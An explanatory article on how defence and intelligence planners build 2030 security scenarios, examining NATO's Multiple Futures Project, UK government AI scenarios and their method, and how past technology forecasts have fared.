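# Emerging technology and artificial intelligence in security scenarios for 2030

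## What is a 2030 security scenario, and what does calling technology a driver mean?

A 2030 security scenario is a written account of how the world might look in 2030, including its wars, alliances, economies and weapons, which a government can use to test its plans. Intelligence services, defence ministries, NATO and research institutes have written such accounts since the late 2000s. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, published a widely read set in *Global Trends 2030* (2012). *Global Trends 2030* sketched four alternative worlds and named six "game-changers" that could push events toward one or another. Ensia (2013), an environmental magazine, listed the six as a crisis-prone global economy, a gap in governance, the potential for increased conflict, wider regional instability, the role of the United States and the impact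 of new technologies.

New technologies are an odd item on that list. A reader can picture the economy going well or badly, or conflict spreading or not, but "new technologies" is a whole class of objects, and the phrase doesn't specify what they would change or how. The meaning of the Council's claim depends on a handful of words that foresight writers use in their own way.

### The vocabulary

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. It is not a prediction, and planners usually write several that cannot all come true. The *Multiple Futures Project* (2009), from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance's future forces, describes four. In one, New Power Politics, competing regional powers hold a fragile balance while weapons of mass destruction spread. A planner can ask how NATO would fare in that world without believing it will arrive.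 General James Mattis, who then led the command, wrote that the aim was to have "the fewest regrets" about readiness.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that somebody can later score. The same NATO planners made one when they wrote that large-scale conventional confrontation was unlikely. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against that forecast, but it is hard to say how heavily, because the planners gave no probability and unlikely things do happen. A reviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was similarly frustrated that *Global Trends 2030* offered plausible worlds instead of a probability for each game-changer.

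The usual reply is that probabilities belong to forecasting, which is a different discipline. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) explains that forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they grow unreliable over long periods, whereas futures thinking allows for the system to change. This is a fair distinction, but forecasts still appear in foresight studies. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible, but then lists 22 trends, all phrased with "will".

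GO-Science's glossary defines a trend as a visible or emerging pattern of events that suggests change. One of the Ministry's 22 trends is the intensifying competition among companies and among states for a technological edge. A trend becomes a driver when it affects what the planner cares about. For example, ageing is a trend in many populations, and it becomes a driver for a defence ministry because it shrinks the pool of recruits.

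The National Intelligence Council's two main terms distinguish drivers by how certain their course is. A megatrend is a factor likely to occur under any scenario, such as the diffusion of power away from a few dominant states. A game-changer is a critical variable whose direction is much less certain, such as the potential for increased conflict. GO-Science makes a similar distinction between a "predetermined element", which has a high impact and a certain outcome, and a critical uncertainty, which is important but has an uncertain outcome. Whether China will overtake the United States as the leading power is a critical uncertainty for almost any defence ministry. Analysts build scenarios around critical uncertainties because predetermined elements are the same in every scenario. They may take two possible outcomes for each of two uncertainties and combine them into four scenarios, or use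 morphological analysis, which means listing all combinations of outcomes on several axes and removing those that contradict themselves.

Analysts classify drivers by judgement rather than measurement. The Ministry of Defence, for example, plotted its 22 trends on a chart of impact against uncertainty, drawing on its own analysis and a network of foresight practitioners. It acknowledges that the placements are subjective.

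A wild card is an event that breaks established patterns, so past trends can't be used to predict it. *Wildcard scenarios*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, includes a solar flare that wipes out satellite communications and a quantum computer that breaks current encryption. In 2009, NATO's planners used the term "strategic surprise" and added two to each of their four futures. One was an attack on a large city with a weapon of mass destruction, and the other was a global pandemic with hundreds of millions of casualties. Covid-19, which arrived eleven years later, was far milder than the pandemic they had imagined. The NATO Defense College prefers the term "Dragon King" for a rare and very large event that can still be imagined, and therefore anticipated to some degree.

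These labels depend a good deal on when the analyst writes. In 2009, a machine that could write working software would have counted as a wild card. By 2024, the Ministry of Defence was listing growing dependence on artificial intelligence among its ordinary trends.

### Why planners look so far ahead

Large weapons take a long time to build and then stay in service for decades. The US Navy, for example, has called its Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, its top priority since 2013. It bought the first boat in fiscal year 2021 and the second in 2024, and plans to buy the other ten at one a year through 2035, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Report to Congress on Navy's Columbia-class Submarine Program 2 October 2025* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* put the delay to the first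 boat at about 17 months. The builder says it will be ready by 2028, but the Navy's budget documents still list March 2029, as the defence site 19FortyFive noted. Either date leaves little slack, since Navy officials told Congress, in testimony reported by Janes, that the boat must be ready for patrol by fiscal year 2031 because the Ohio-class submarines it replaces date from the 1980s and are wearing out.

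Each Columbia-class submarine has a design life of 42 years. If the twelfth takes about six years from purchase to delivery, as the second is on course to do, it will still be at sea in the early 2080s. Its designers have had to assume something about how well an enemy will be able to find submarines by then, and a scenario is one way to write that assumption down so others can challenge it. The UK Ministry of Defence made the same case for an earlier edition of its trends study, arguing that planners without a described future tend to assume one that fits their preconceptions.

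Submarines are an extreme case, but other major weapons also take a long time to deliver. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the most expensive US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. It expects the average to rise because several programmes have postponed interim milestones without moving their delivery dates.

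Most of the organisations that write these studies must themselves plan over these timescales. The UK Ministry of Defence has published *Global Strategic Trends* since 2003, and the current edition looks to 2055. Its companion, *Future Operating Environments 2040*, describes the conditions in which British forces may have to operate. NATO followed its 2009 project with others, most recently NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), which looks to 2043. Research institutes also write studies, either on commission or on their own initiative. The Clingendael Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch institute, produced *NATO Future Worlds* for a NATO study of the military capabilities the alliance would need in 10 to 25 years.

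*Global Trends*, the best-known intelligence series, has stopped. It came out every four years, lately from the Strategic Futures Group, until the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, moved to abolish the group in August 2025, as Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported. Her office, ODNI, said in its *Fact Sheet* that the group had pushed a partisan agenda and that a draft of the 2025 report violated professional standards of analysis. Former officials instead told the New York Times that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. On either account, the choice of drivers had political consequences for the people who made it.

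### Three meanings of "driver"

Technology is on nearly every list of drivers. NATO named it as one of nine in 2009, and the UK Ministry of Defence named it as one of six in 2024. But "technology is a driver" can mean three different things, some of them stronger claims than others.

Calling technology a driver can mean that technology causes change, largely regardless of what governments want. The Ministry of Defence comes close to this when it writes that growth in sensors, data, processing power and artificial intelligence will affect virtually every area of human life. It can also mean that technology permits change. NATO's planners expected readily available advanced technology to enable "determined adversaries" to attack the alliance in new ways, but they did not attribute the adversaries' determination to the technology. Or "technology" may be just a heading, which commits the writer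 to little beyond covering the topic. GO-Science suggests sorting drivers into PESTLE categories (political, economic, societal, technological, legislative, environmental) so that a workshop does not overlook an area.

The NATO study mixes all three. Its planners placed technology among six "deterministic drivers", a name that implies causation. But they defined the driver as "the evolution and availability of technology up to 2030", which is really a heading because it specifies no direction or mechanism. They also named technology as a relevant driver in only one of their four futures, Clash of Modernities, in which rich societies depend on fragile computer networks. A force that determined the future regardless of anyone's choices should operate in all four. However, the planners said they gave the drivers different weights in different futures, so they may only have meant that technology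 mattered most in that one.

The difference has testable consequences. Suppose the tools for attacking an electricity grid through its computers become cheap. If cheap tools cause attacks, attacks should rise at roughly the same rate wherever grids are exposed. If the tools only permit attacks, the attacks should cluster where some government or criminal group has a motive, and two countries with equally exposed grids could suffer very different numbers of attacks over the decade. If "cyber attack" is on the list only because the workshop needed an entry under "technology", no pattern of attacks could show the list to be wrong. A minister who believes that cheap tools cause attacks should harden every grid, while one who believes that they only permit attacks might get more from deterring the few actors with a motive.

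Most statements about technology in these studies make more sense as claims about what it permits than about what it determines. The Ministry of Defence seems to lean towards this reading. After listing the technical unknowns, it adds that how people, societies and states adapt is "perhaps more important". Scholars have argued for decades over whether technology determines social outcomes, and a list of drivers does not settle that argument.

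### Terms from artificial intelligence and nuclear strategy

The technology in newer scenarios is very often artificial intelligence (AI), and most of what people now call AI is machine learning. Engineers have a program adjust its own numerical settings until its outputs fit a large body of examples, rather than writing out the rules themselves. An air force might train such a program on labelled satellite photographs until it can pick out aircraft on a runway. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous amounts of text; it can answer questions, reason through problems and write code. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human input. It might search files, run a program, check the result and try again. Many current agents are built around a language model.

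Compute is the processing power used to train and run these systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, so governments can count it and restrict its export more easily than they can restrict ideas or software. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The term is hard to define precisely in a 2030 scenario because it refers to systems that nobody has built yet.

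Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. It depends heavily on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a state could still use after a first strike against it. Missile submarines such as the Columbia class serve that purpose because they are hard to find. A technology that made them easy to find could weaken stability even before any fighting began.

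### 2030 at close range

When NATO's planners finished their report in April 2009, 2030 was more than twenty years away, which was enough time to order a new class of ship and have it at sea. In December 2026, it is four years away. A major US weapon programme that started today and took the GAO's average of 12 years would deliver near the end of 2038. Even a programme on the Pentagon's rapid route, which is intended to take five years, would finish after 2030. The GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

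Most of the large ships and aircraft of 2030 are already in service or on order. Software can change faster, because an armed force can replace it within months on equipment it already owns. GO-Science pictures the future as a cone of possibilities that widens with distance from the present. At 2030, the cone is very narrow for submarines but still fairly wide for the software that helps their crews interpret sonar.

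Planners have begun to treat 2030 as a deadline. Participants in a NATO futures workshop at Wilton Park, a British venue for diplomatic conferences, called for a plan to shift the main responsibility for Europe's defence to Europeans, with milestones in 2030 and 2035. They also expected AI-driven autonomous systems to have a particularly strong effect on warfare. NATO Defense College's *What if…?*, published in January 2026, presents ten "Dragon King" events for 2030, a term whose use in NATO the college coined. Seventeen of the twenty-one years that the 2009 planners set out to imagine have passed, so readers can now compare their expectations with what happened.

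## How do analysts build a scenario from technology?

Analysts usually list the forces they think matter, suppose an outcome for each, and write a story that combines those outcomes coherently. NATO used this method in its Multiple Futures Project, as did the UK government in its AI scenarios, and both published accounts of how they did it. The UK account is more useful because a reader can redo part of the work.

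### NATO's nine drivers

NATO's planners began in May 2008 at their command's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. Baun (2016), in *The Evolution of NATO*, puts the budget at $1.1 million. The planners read 19 national studies of the future security environment and their command's earlier work, then held 21 workshops and meetings with more than 500 experts from 45 countries. They kept nine drivers that had "a high degree of commonality" across this material.

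NATO Allied Command Transformation called three of the nine drivers "structural", meaning they have shaped events for centuries. Friction is how hard it is for states to reach decisions together, integration is how closely trade ties their economies, and asymmetry is the gap in wealth and power between them. The planners looked at how these three interact to identify the six "deterministic" drivers they expected to matter most in the coming decades: state capacity, resources, climate change, technology, demographics and competing ideologies.

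New Power Politics, one of the published futures, rests on two structural drivers (friction and a lack of integration) and two deterministic ones (resources and ideologies). Like the other published futures, it departs from the obvious way to use such a list, which is to treat the three structural drivers as a frame and vary the other six inside it. The planners didn't state how much weight each driver had, and their summary and main text list different drivers for two of the four futures.

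| Future | Drivers in the summary | Drivers in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Side of Exclusivity | Integration, climate change, resources, state capacity | Integration, climate change, resources, ideologies |
| Deceptive Stability | Demographics, resources, friction | Demographics, resources, asymmetry, ideologies |
| Clash of Modernities | Technology, demographics, ideologies | Technology, demographics, ideologies |
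| New Power Politics | Friction, ideologies, resources, integration | Friction, ideologies, resources, integration |

In the main text, competing ideologies shape all four futures and state capacity shapes none. In the summary, ideologies shape two and asymmetry shapes none. The discrepancy may come from careless editing, or the planners may have developed the stories in discussion and attached the drivers afterwards.

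A planner can set friction high or low on a scale from cooperation to confrontation, but has no such scale for technology. The closest substitute is a remark in the summary that technology is likely to produce "breakthrough events", with no example. None of the four futures covers what would happen if technology advanced more slowly than expected, or if one side got far ahead.

To turn the futures into advice, the planners then drew about 40 "risk conditions" from the four stories, matched these with possible sources of threat, and derived 33 security implications and 26 military ones. The technology driver appeared in Clash of Modernities, where it produced risk conditions such as vulnerable infrastructure and criminals' exploitation of technology. NATO's defence planners therefore considered technology largely as a weakness in the alliance's own societies.

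They also ran their two strategic surprises through each future. One of these, a pandemic, does different damage in each. In Clash of Modernities, advanced health systems limit the harm in rich countries, and the main danger is that people shift their loyalty to whoever can supply vaccines. In New Power Politics, powerful states compete for the vaccines and the risk of war rises. This seems to be the most disciplined part of the project, since it keeps the event the same and changes only the world in which it happens.

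### The UK grid

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built its AI scenarios in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) describes a four-stage method that combines expert workshops with morphological analysis.

The analysts first listed 27 "sub-uncertainties", such as whether AI systems will improve themselves, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) sets its own goals and improves itself. The Office concedes that this two-way split is "unrealistically binary" but says it was needed to keep the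 number of scenarios manageable.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible futures. In the third stage, the analysts tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. In the last stage, the analysts wrote these five up as full narratives and restored the detail lost by limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes.

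In the consistency check, analysts consider only two outcomes at a time, which is much easier than considering five at once. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so the analysts make 40 judgements. That is more than the 32 possible futures, but ten axes would give 1,024 futures and only 180 judgements.

However, each judgement has a large effect. If the analysts decide that two outcomes can't occur together, they remove every future that contains both. The other three axes can still vary, so this removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures, a quarter of the total. A second judgement may remove fewer, because the first may already have removed some of the futures it forbids.

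The Office's method chapter does not list the pairs of outcomes it ruled out. If the analysts worked only by forbidding pairs, they needed at least four rulings to leave exactly 13 futures. Four are enough if each shares an outcome with the next, as when A excludes B, B excludes C, C excludes D, and D excludes E. So as few as four judgements out of 40 could have removed more than half of the futures. The vote left even more room for choice, because there are 1,287 ways to pick five scenarios from 13. The experts voted for diversity and interest, so the number of scenarios in which something happens does not show how likely it is.

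### What a single judgement does

Analysts might decide that very capable AI rules out global cooperation, because no state would share such an advantage and each would race to get it first. Others could argue that a dangerous enough technology pushes rivals into agreements, as nuclear weapons did with the United States and the Soviet Union. Both arguments are reasonable, but analysts can enter only a yes or a no in the grid.

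If the analysts choose "no", 24 futures remain. Eight have very capable AI and no cooperation. The other 16 have weaker AI, and half of those are cooperative. A ministry that used these futures to test a treaty on inspecting data centres would find no cooperation to support it in any future with very capable AI. The ministry might well report this as a finding, although the analysts assumed it when they chose "no".

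A similar pattern appears in the published scenarios. The Government Office for Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Global cooperation never scores above 3, and it reaches 3 only in the scenario where capability scores 1. In the two scenarios where capability scores 5, cooperation scores 1 and 2. The cause may be a forbidden pair, the vote, or the Office's decision to leave out largely benign futures so that every scenario would give policymakers a problem to solve. The Office calls it a consistent theme of the scenarios that problems are harder to manage without global measures. That is quite plausible, but the scenarios are weak evidence for it because they include no highly cooperative future for comparison.

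Access and safety are even more closely linked. The two scenarios with the most open access score 1 and 2 on safety, and the three with the most controlled access score 4 or 5. An official using the set to think about open-source AI would therefore see open models only in scenarios with low safety scores.

Analysts also make judgements when they define the axes, before any consistency check. In the 2023 grid, the "higher use" outcome combined AI embedded in daily life with a public that felt positive about it. The analysts thus excluded heavy use by a resentful public without testing that combination.

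### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, kept the method but fixed some of these problems. After peer review, the Office separated labour displacement from adoption, so that a scenario could have widespread AI without mass job losses. It also removed public sentiment from the definitions of high and low adoption. High global cooperation no longer requires less conflict in the world. States can keep competing and militarising AI while they agree on shared standards, which is closer to how arms control has worked between rivals.

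The new set includes a scenario with strong cooperation and AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks. But the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything still has weak cooperation, so a planner who wants to examine AI that capable with strong cooperation will have to write that scenario.

The revision also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. This assumption works much like a forbidden pair. The Office acknowledges that legal, regulatory and cultural barriers could break the link. An armed force might have access to excellent AI but be unable to use it because its lawyers, security rules or purchasing system prevent it, while a less cautious opponent goes ahead.

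Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 futures and 60 pairwise judgements, and each forbidden pair of outcomes would remove 16 futures. The revised axes, however, are five-point scales. If analysts treated every point as a separate outcome, they would face 375 judgements and 15,625 futures, too many futures to read and vote on.

Analysts can handle larger grids by replacing yes-or-no rulings with numbers. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model of global risks in which each factor can take three to five states. A large matrix records a numerical judgement of how strongly each state of one factor would affect every state of the others in 2040. An entry in such a matrix could record that very capable AI makes cooperation somewhat harder, and a critic could change the number to see how the results change. But the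 numbers are still judgements, and having many more of them creates more chances for error.

### Using the finished scenarios

GO-Science suggests three exercises. Suppose the UK Ministry of Defence plans to run its intelligence analysis on an AI model rented from an American company.

In a stress test, officials test the plan against each scenario. They work out what would help or hinder it, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to change now. If access is controlled and cooperation is poor, the supplier or its government might cut off the Ministry's access. With open access, the Ministry could run a similar model on its own computers, but so could its adversaries. A plan that includes a tested substitute works in both scenarios.

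Backcasting starts from a future the officials want. They might decide that by 2030 the Ministry should be able to change suppliers within a week. They then work backwards, noting what would have to be true in 2029, 2028 and 2027. They separate the steps they control, such as contract terms, from those they can only influence, such as American export policy.

In the third exercise, officials pick an unlikely event, such as the theft of the model, and check whether the plan would still work. They also consider whether the event would make each scenario more or less likely.

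These exercises only work if the scenarios leave out the policy being tested. GO-Science therefore wrote its scenarios with no new UK government action, though it admits that the government is unlikely to do nothing until 2030. This approach is sensible for domestic policy but less suited to defence, where other states respond to what a government does. If Britain fields a new AI system and a rival responds with its own, the scenario officials were testing against has changed, and the worksheet has no obvious place to record that.

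### Whether the exercises improve decisions

The results depend heavily on who takes part. GO-Science quickly consulted more than 70 people, and it warns that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives. NATO consulted far more people, then favoured the drivers that most of its sources had in common. That rule filters out eccentric ideas, along with anything that only one country's analysts had noticed.

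The choice of people mattered at the later stages too. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multiple Futures Homepage* describes a workshop in Athens in January 2009, the second and last on military implications. Its five talks covered subjects such as Russia's return to south-east Europe, the region's energy supply and Islam in the Balkans, and none had technology in its title. Small groups then selected the military implications they thought most important, and computer scientists might have selected different ones.

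Both studies also leave out estimates of how likely their scenarios are. The Government Office for Science argues that under deep uncertainty, more data and calculation can't settle how likely each scenario is, so it is better to look for policies that work in all of them. That is good advice when such a policy exists, but often none does. If a plan does well in four scenarios and disastrously in the fifth, the minister has to decide how seriously to take the fifth, which amounts to implicitly estimating its probability.

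Most of the evidence that such studies are worth doing concerns whether people used them. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. NATO appointed a director to carry its project's findings forward, above all into the alliance's next strategy statement, the 2010 Strategic Concept. Baun describes the project as a main resource for that document. An article in Controversies in Military Ethics & Security Policy (2018) credits the project with recognising many of the threats behind NATO's changes since its 2014 summit in Wales. This seems generous, because those changes were largely a response to Russia's seizure of Crimea, and the project had judged large-scale conventional confrontation unlikely.

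None of this shows that the decisions were better, and neither does agreement among studies. Baun compared NATO's strategy with other long-range studies to see whether the alliance was planning for the right threats, but these studies were not independent of one another. One came from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank that had hosted a discussion for the NATO project in 2008.

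The few controlled tests of scenario planning have had mixed results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), had participants work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to so many outcomes that the total for mutually exclusive ones exceeded 100%, and their forecasts got worse. People tend to judge an event more likely when a vivid story makes it easier to imagine. But Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), found in an experiment that scenario planning improved decision quality and weakened the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Such experiments can't show whether a defence ministry that uses scenarios buys better equipment over twenty years.

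Practitioners would say that Tetlock tested the wrong thing. GO-Science presents futures work as a way to challenge assumptions and counter intellectual bias, and it warns participants against groupthink and purely utopian or dystopian stories. On this view, a planner who overestimates the chance of an unlikely war may still be better prepared than one who never considered it. This is partly right, since governments do neglect unlikely disasters. But preparing for one danger takes money from preparing for another, so overestimating a danger can divert money from others. Officials could also test whether an exercise challenges their assumptions by writing down their plans beforehand, recording what they changed afterwards and why, and comparing both versions with what happened.

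## What did studies from 2009 to 2020 expect of computing and AI, and how has it turned out?

NATO's planners in 2009, the National Intelligence Council in 2012 and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in 2020 all expected computing to matter more in war by 2030. They were right about that and about several of the dangers that would follow. But AI had only a small part in the two US studies, and NATO's planners did not mention it in their summary or in any of their four futures.

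### What the studies expected

Planners at NATO Allied Command Transformation saw technology mainly as a source of vulnerability. They expected adversaries to prefer subversion to open attack, and thought these adversaries would mix conventional fighting with terrorism and organised crime, use instant worldwide media to turn people against liberal values, and exploit weaknesses in space and cyberspace. They expected most of the danger to come from collapsing states, extremism, illegal migration and scarce resources.

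The four futures reflect those worries. In Dark Side of Exclusivity, climate change and badly distributed resources weaken poor states, and rich ones have to decide whether to step in. In Deceptive Stability, rich countries are so absorbed by ageing populations and young migrants that they neglect threats building elsewhere. In New Power Politics, regional powers compete. Only Clash of Modernities is mainly about technology. Its rich cities run on computer networks that solve problems in real time but also create them, while crime and resentment grow outside the cities. The planners imagined a weapon of mass destruction hitting a major port in that world. They expected the economic damage to spread through tightly linked economies, the attackers to be very hard to identify, and the recovery to leave people with fewer civil liberties.

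The National Intelligence Council gave technology far more room in *Global Trends 2030*, which it called the most widely disseminated edition in the series. The report's technology "game-changer" was whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and relieve the strain on resources, health and cities. The council sorted the candidate technologies into four arenas. Information technology covered large-scale data processing, social networks and "smart" cities. Automation and manufacturing covered robots, self-driving vehicles and 3D printing. Resource technologies included genetically modified crops, solar power and new ways of extracting oil and gas. Health technologies ranged from managing disease to augmenting the human body.

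The Council discussed AI in connection with data. Organisations were collecting information much faster than they could use it, and the Council hoped AI would help get the right facts to the right people without overwhelming them. It also listed data visualisation and better management practices as remedies. It treated quantum computing, which might one day solve some problems far beyond the reach of ordinary computers, as a wild card.

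This looks like a large oversight now, but the evidence was very new. In October 2012, weeks before the Council published its report in December, a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That result started much of the investment behind today's AI systems, but an analyst who had spent two years collecting expert opinion could hardly have built the report around something so recent.

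The Council worried that individuals and small groups would gain access to precision-strike weapons, cyber tools and biological weapons, and could then do damage that only states could do before. It also thought the risk of war between states was rising, though it did not expect a world war involving all the major powers.

RAND's *The Future of Warfare in 2030* (Cohen, Chandler and colleagues, 2020) is the most specific of the three studies. Written for the US Air Force, it tries to predict whom the United States will fight, where, how and why. The team identified about three dozen trends and interviewed more than 120 experts in nine countries, including China. They finished the research in August 2018, before Covid-19 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

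Cohen and colleagues expected America's main adversaries to remain China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. They expected its allies to be less constant, as Asian countries hedged against Chinese power and Europe became more fragmented and inward-looking. They thought the next American war was most likely to be in the Middle East, but that a war in the Indo-Pacific would be the most dangerous. They described four kinds of conflict, each needing somewhat different forces: counterterrorism, "gray-zone" conflict (hostile acts kept below the level of open war), fights against weaker states using asymmetric methods, and high-end war against a major power. They also thought sanctions would become less effective as the American and allied share of the world economy shrank, leaving the United States with fewer alternatives to fighting.

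AI was one of the military trends in the RAND series, so it had a firmer place than in 2012. The brief advice was that the US military would need to invest in automation, along with precision, longer range and information warfare, because armed forces were making more use of AI. That is sensible, but so broad that almost any computerized equipment an air force bought would satisfy it.

Cohen and colleagues also compared their work with other official forecasts, including those of the US Joint Staff, the US Air Force and Marine Corps, the Australian Army and the UK Ministry of Defence. They found that government studies tend to cover the same seven categories: political, military, economic, environmental, geographic, legal and informational. Technology is not a separate category, though it is clearly part of the military and informational ones. The common trends they identified were urbanisation,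 uneven growth, climate change and globalisation, and the forecasts were generally bleak. Technology was a common topic, but the studies agreed mostly about other things.

### Eight expectations against events

Many statements in these studies are too vague to check. The eight below are among the more specific, and the verdicts on them are judgements made four years before 2030.

| Study | Expectation for 2030 | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
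|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | Small groups will gain precision weapons | Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016–17; the Houthis in Yemen began hitting merchant ships with missiles and drones in 2023 | Right |
| NATO Allied Command Transformation | Adversaries will attack networked societies through cyberspace | Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015; a ransomware gang's attack led to the closure of a major US fuel pipeline in 2021 | Right, but the planners gave no scale |
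| National Intelligence Council | Biological weapons will come within reach of small groups | No small group has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack | Too vague: access can grow without an attack |
| NATO Allied Command Transformation | Large-scale conventional confrontation is unlikely | Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | Probably wrong |
| National Intelligence Council | War between states will become more likely, but not a world war | Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran, have fought; the great powers have not fought each other directly | Right so far |
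| National Intelligence Council | Armed forces will use more robots for dangerous work | Russia and Ukraine use drones by the million | Right on direction, but with no pace to check |
| National Intelligence Council | AI will help organisations cope with too much data | AI does this, and also writes software and carries out long tasks with little supervision | Right, but far too narrow |
| Cohen and colleagues | European allies will become less willing and able to use force, especially overseas | France pulled its troops out of Mali and Niger, but NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035 | Mostly wrong so far |

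Both failed expectations were about what governments would do. The expectations about technology mostly came true, partly because they were easy to get right. Robots and cyberattacks were already becoming more common when the analysts wrote, and neither prediction included a number that could turn out to be wrong.

RAND's list of adversaries has held up fairly well. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which fits both the list and the view that a fight was most likely in the Middle East. However, in January 2026 American forces also attacked Venezuela, which was not on the list, and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro.

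Predictions about robots are hard to score because experts disagree about how revolutionary the change has been. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that drones transformed the battlefield in Ukraine in an evolutionary way, and that technology alone is unlikely to produce the victories that would count as a revolution. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon called the change in robotics revolutionary in 2018, before most of those drones existed. The article's test for a revolution is victory, while O'Hanlon counts a technology as revolutionary if it lets an armed force do important things it could not attempt before. A drone that finds and kills a tank crew can pass O'Hanlon's test even if neither side is winning the war.

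The forecast about great-power war, though right so far, deserves the least credit of all. A forecast of peace can be correct because the danger was low, or because governments feared a war and worked to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues make this point about the Cold War. American planners look foolish for preparing for a huge war in Europe when the war they got was in Vietnam, but their preparations may have helped deter the European war.

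### How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

A table of eight hand-picked statements can't give an accuracy rate. The most systematic attempt to measure one for military technology is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected forecasts made in the 1990s about roughly the year 2020. Kott explained on the defence site War on the Rocks that they chose such a long horizon partly because the science behind a major weapon can take ten years before its development begins.

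The 81 statements came from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, O'Hanlon's book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000) and a novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. Typical statements were that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, or that swarms of armed drones would destroy many ground targets. The sources sometimes contradicted each other. In one statement, a laser on a combat aircraft would shoot down another aircraft, while in another, laser weapons would not be available on air or ground platforms.

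Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements independently, each covering only the fields they knew. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, some technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it in tests, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. The assessors could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. For "a combat air platform will use tilt-rotor", most gave 0.5 and one gave 0. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

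The mean score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries, or about once in 30 if half-right forecasts count as failures. An earlier review by R. E. Albright found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, with about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, against less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, so forecasters could extend a visible trend.

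In a later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. Generous definitions give the higher figures. Counting every statement that scored at least 0.5 gives 81%, and counting every statement that pointed to a promising and active line of research gives 89%. Army research can stay active for thirty years without producing a weapon, so the 89% is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. A stricter definition, which counts only statements that scored above 0.5, gives 73% (59 of 81).

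The 76% figure is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. A system counted if it existed anywhere by 2020, so one that arrived almost immediately scored as well as one that took twenty years. One statement from O'Hanlon's book was that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks a target for a guided bomb. The US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator drone during the Kosovo war in 1999, before the book came out. A 2013 study led by S. R. Fye, also cited by Kott and Perconti, used a much stricter test. The timing error could be no more than 30% of the forecast's total length, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by up to six years. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead passed.

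Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", which puts careful forecasters at a disadvantage. But they dropped statements that were too vague to assess, so careless forecasters weren't marked down for them. They also left out naval, air, nuclear, chemical and biological technology, so the result is mainly about ground warfare.

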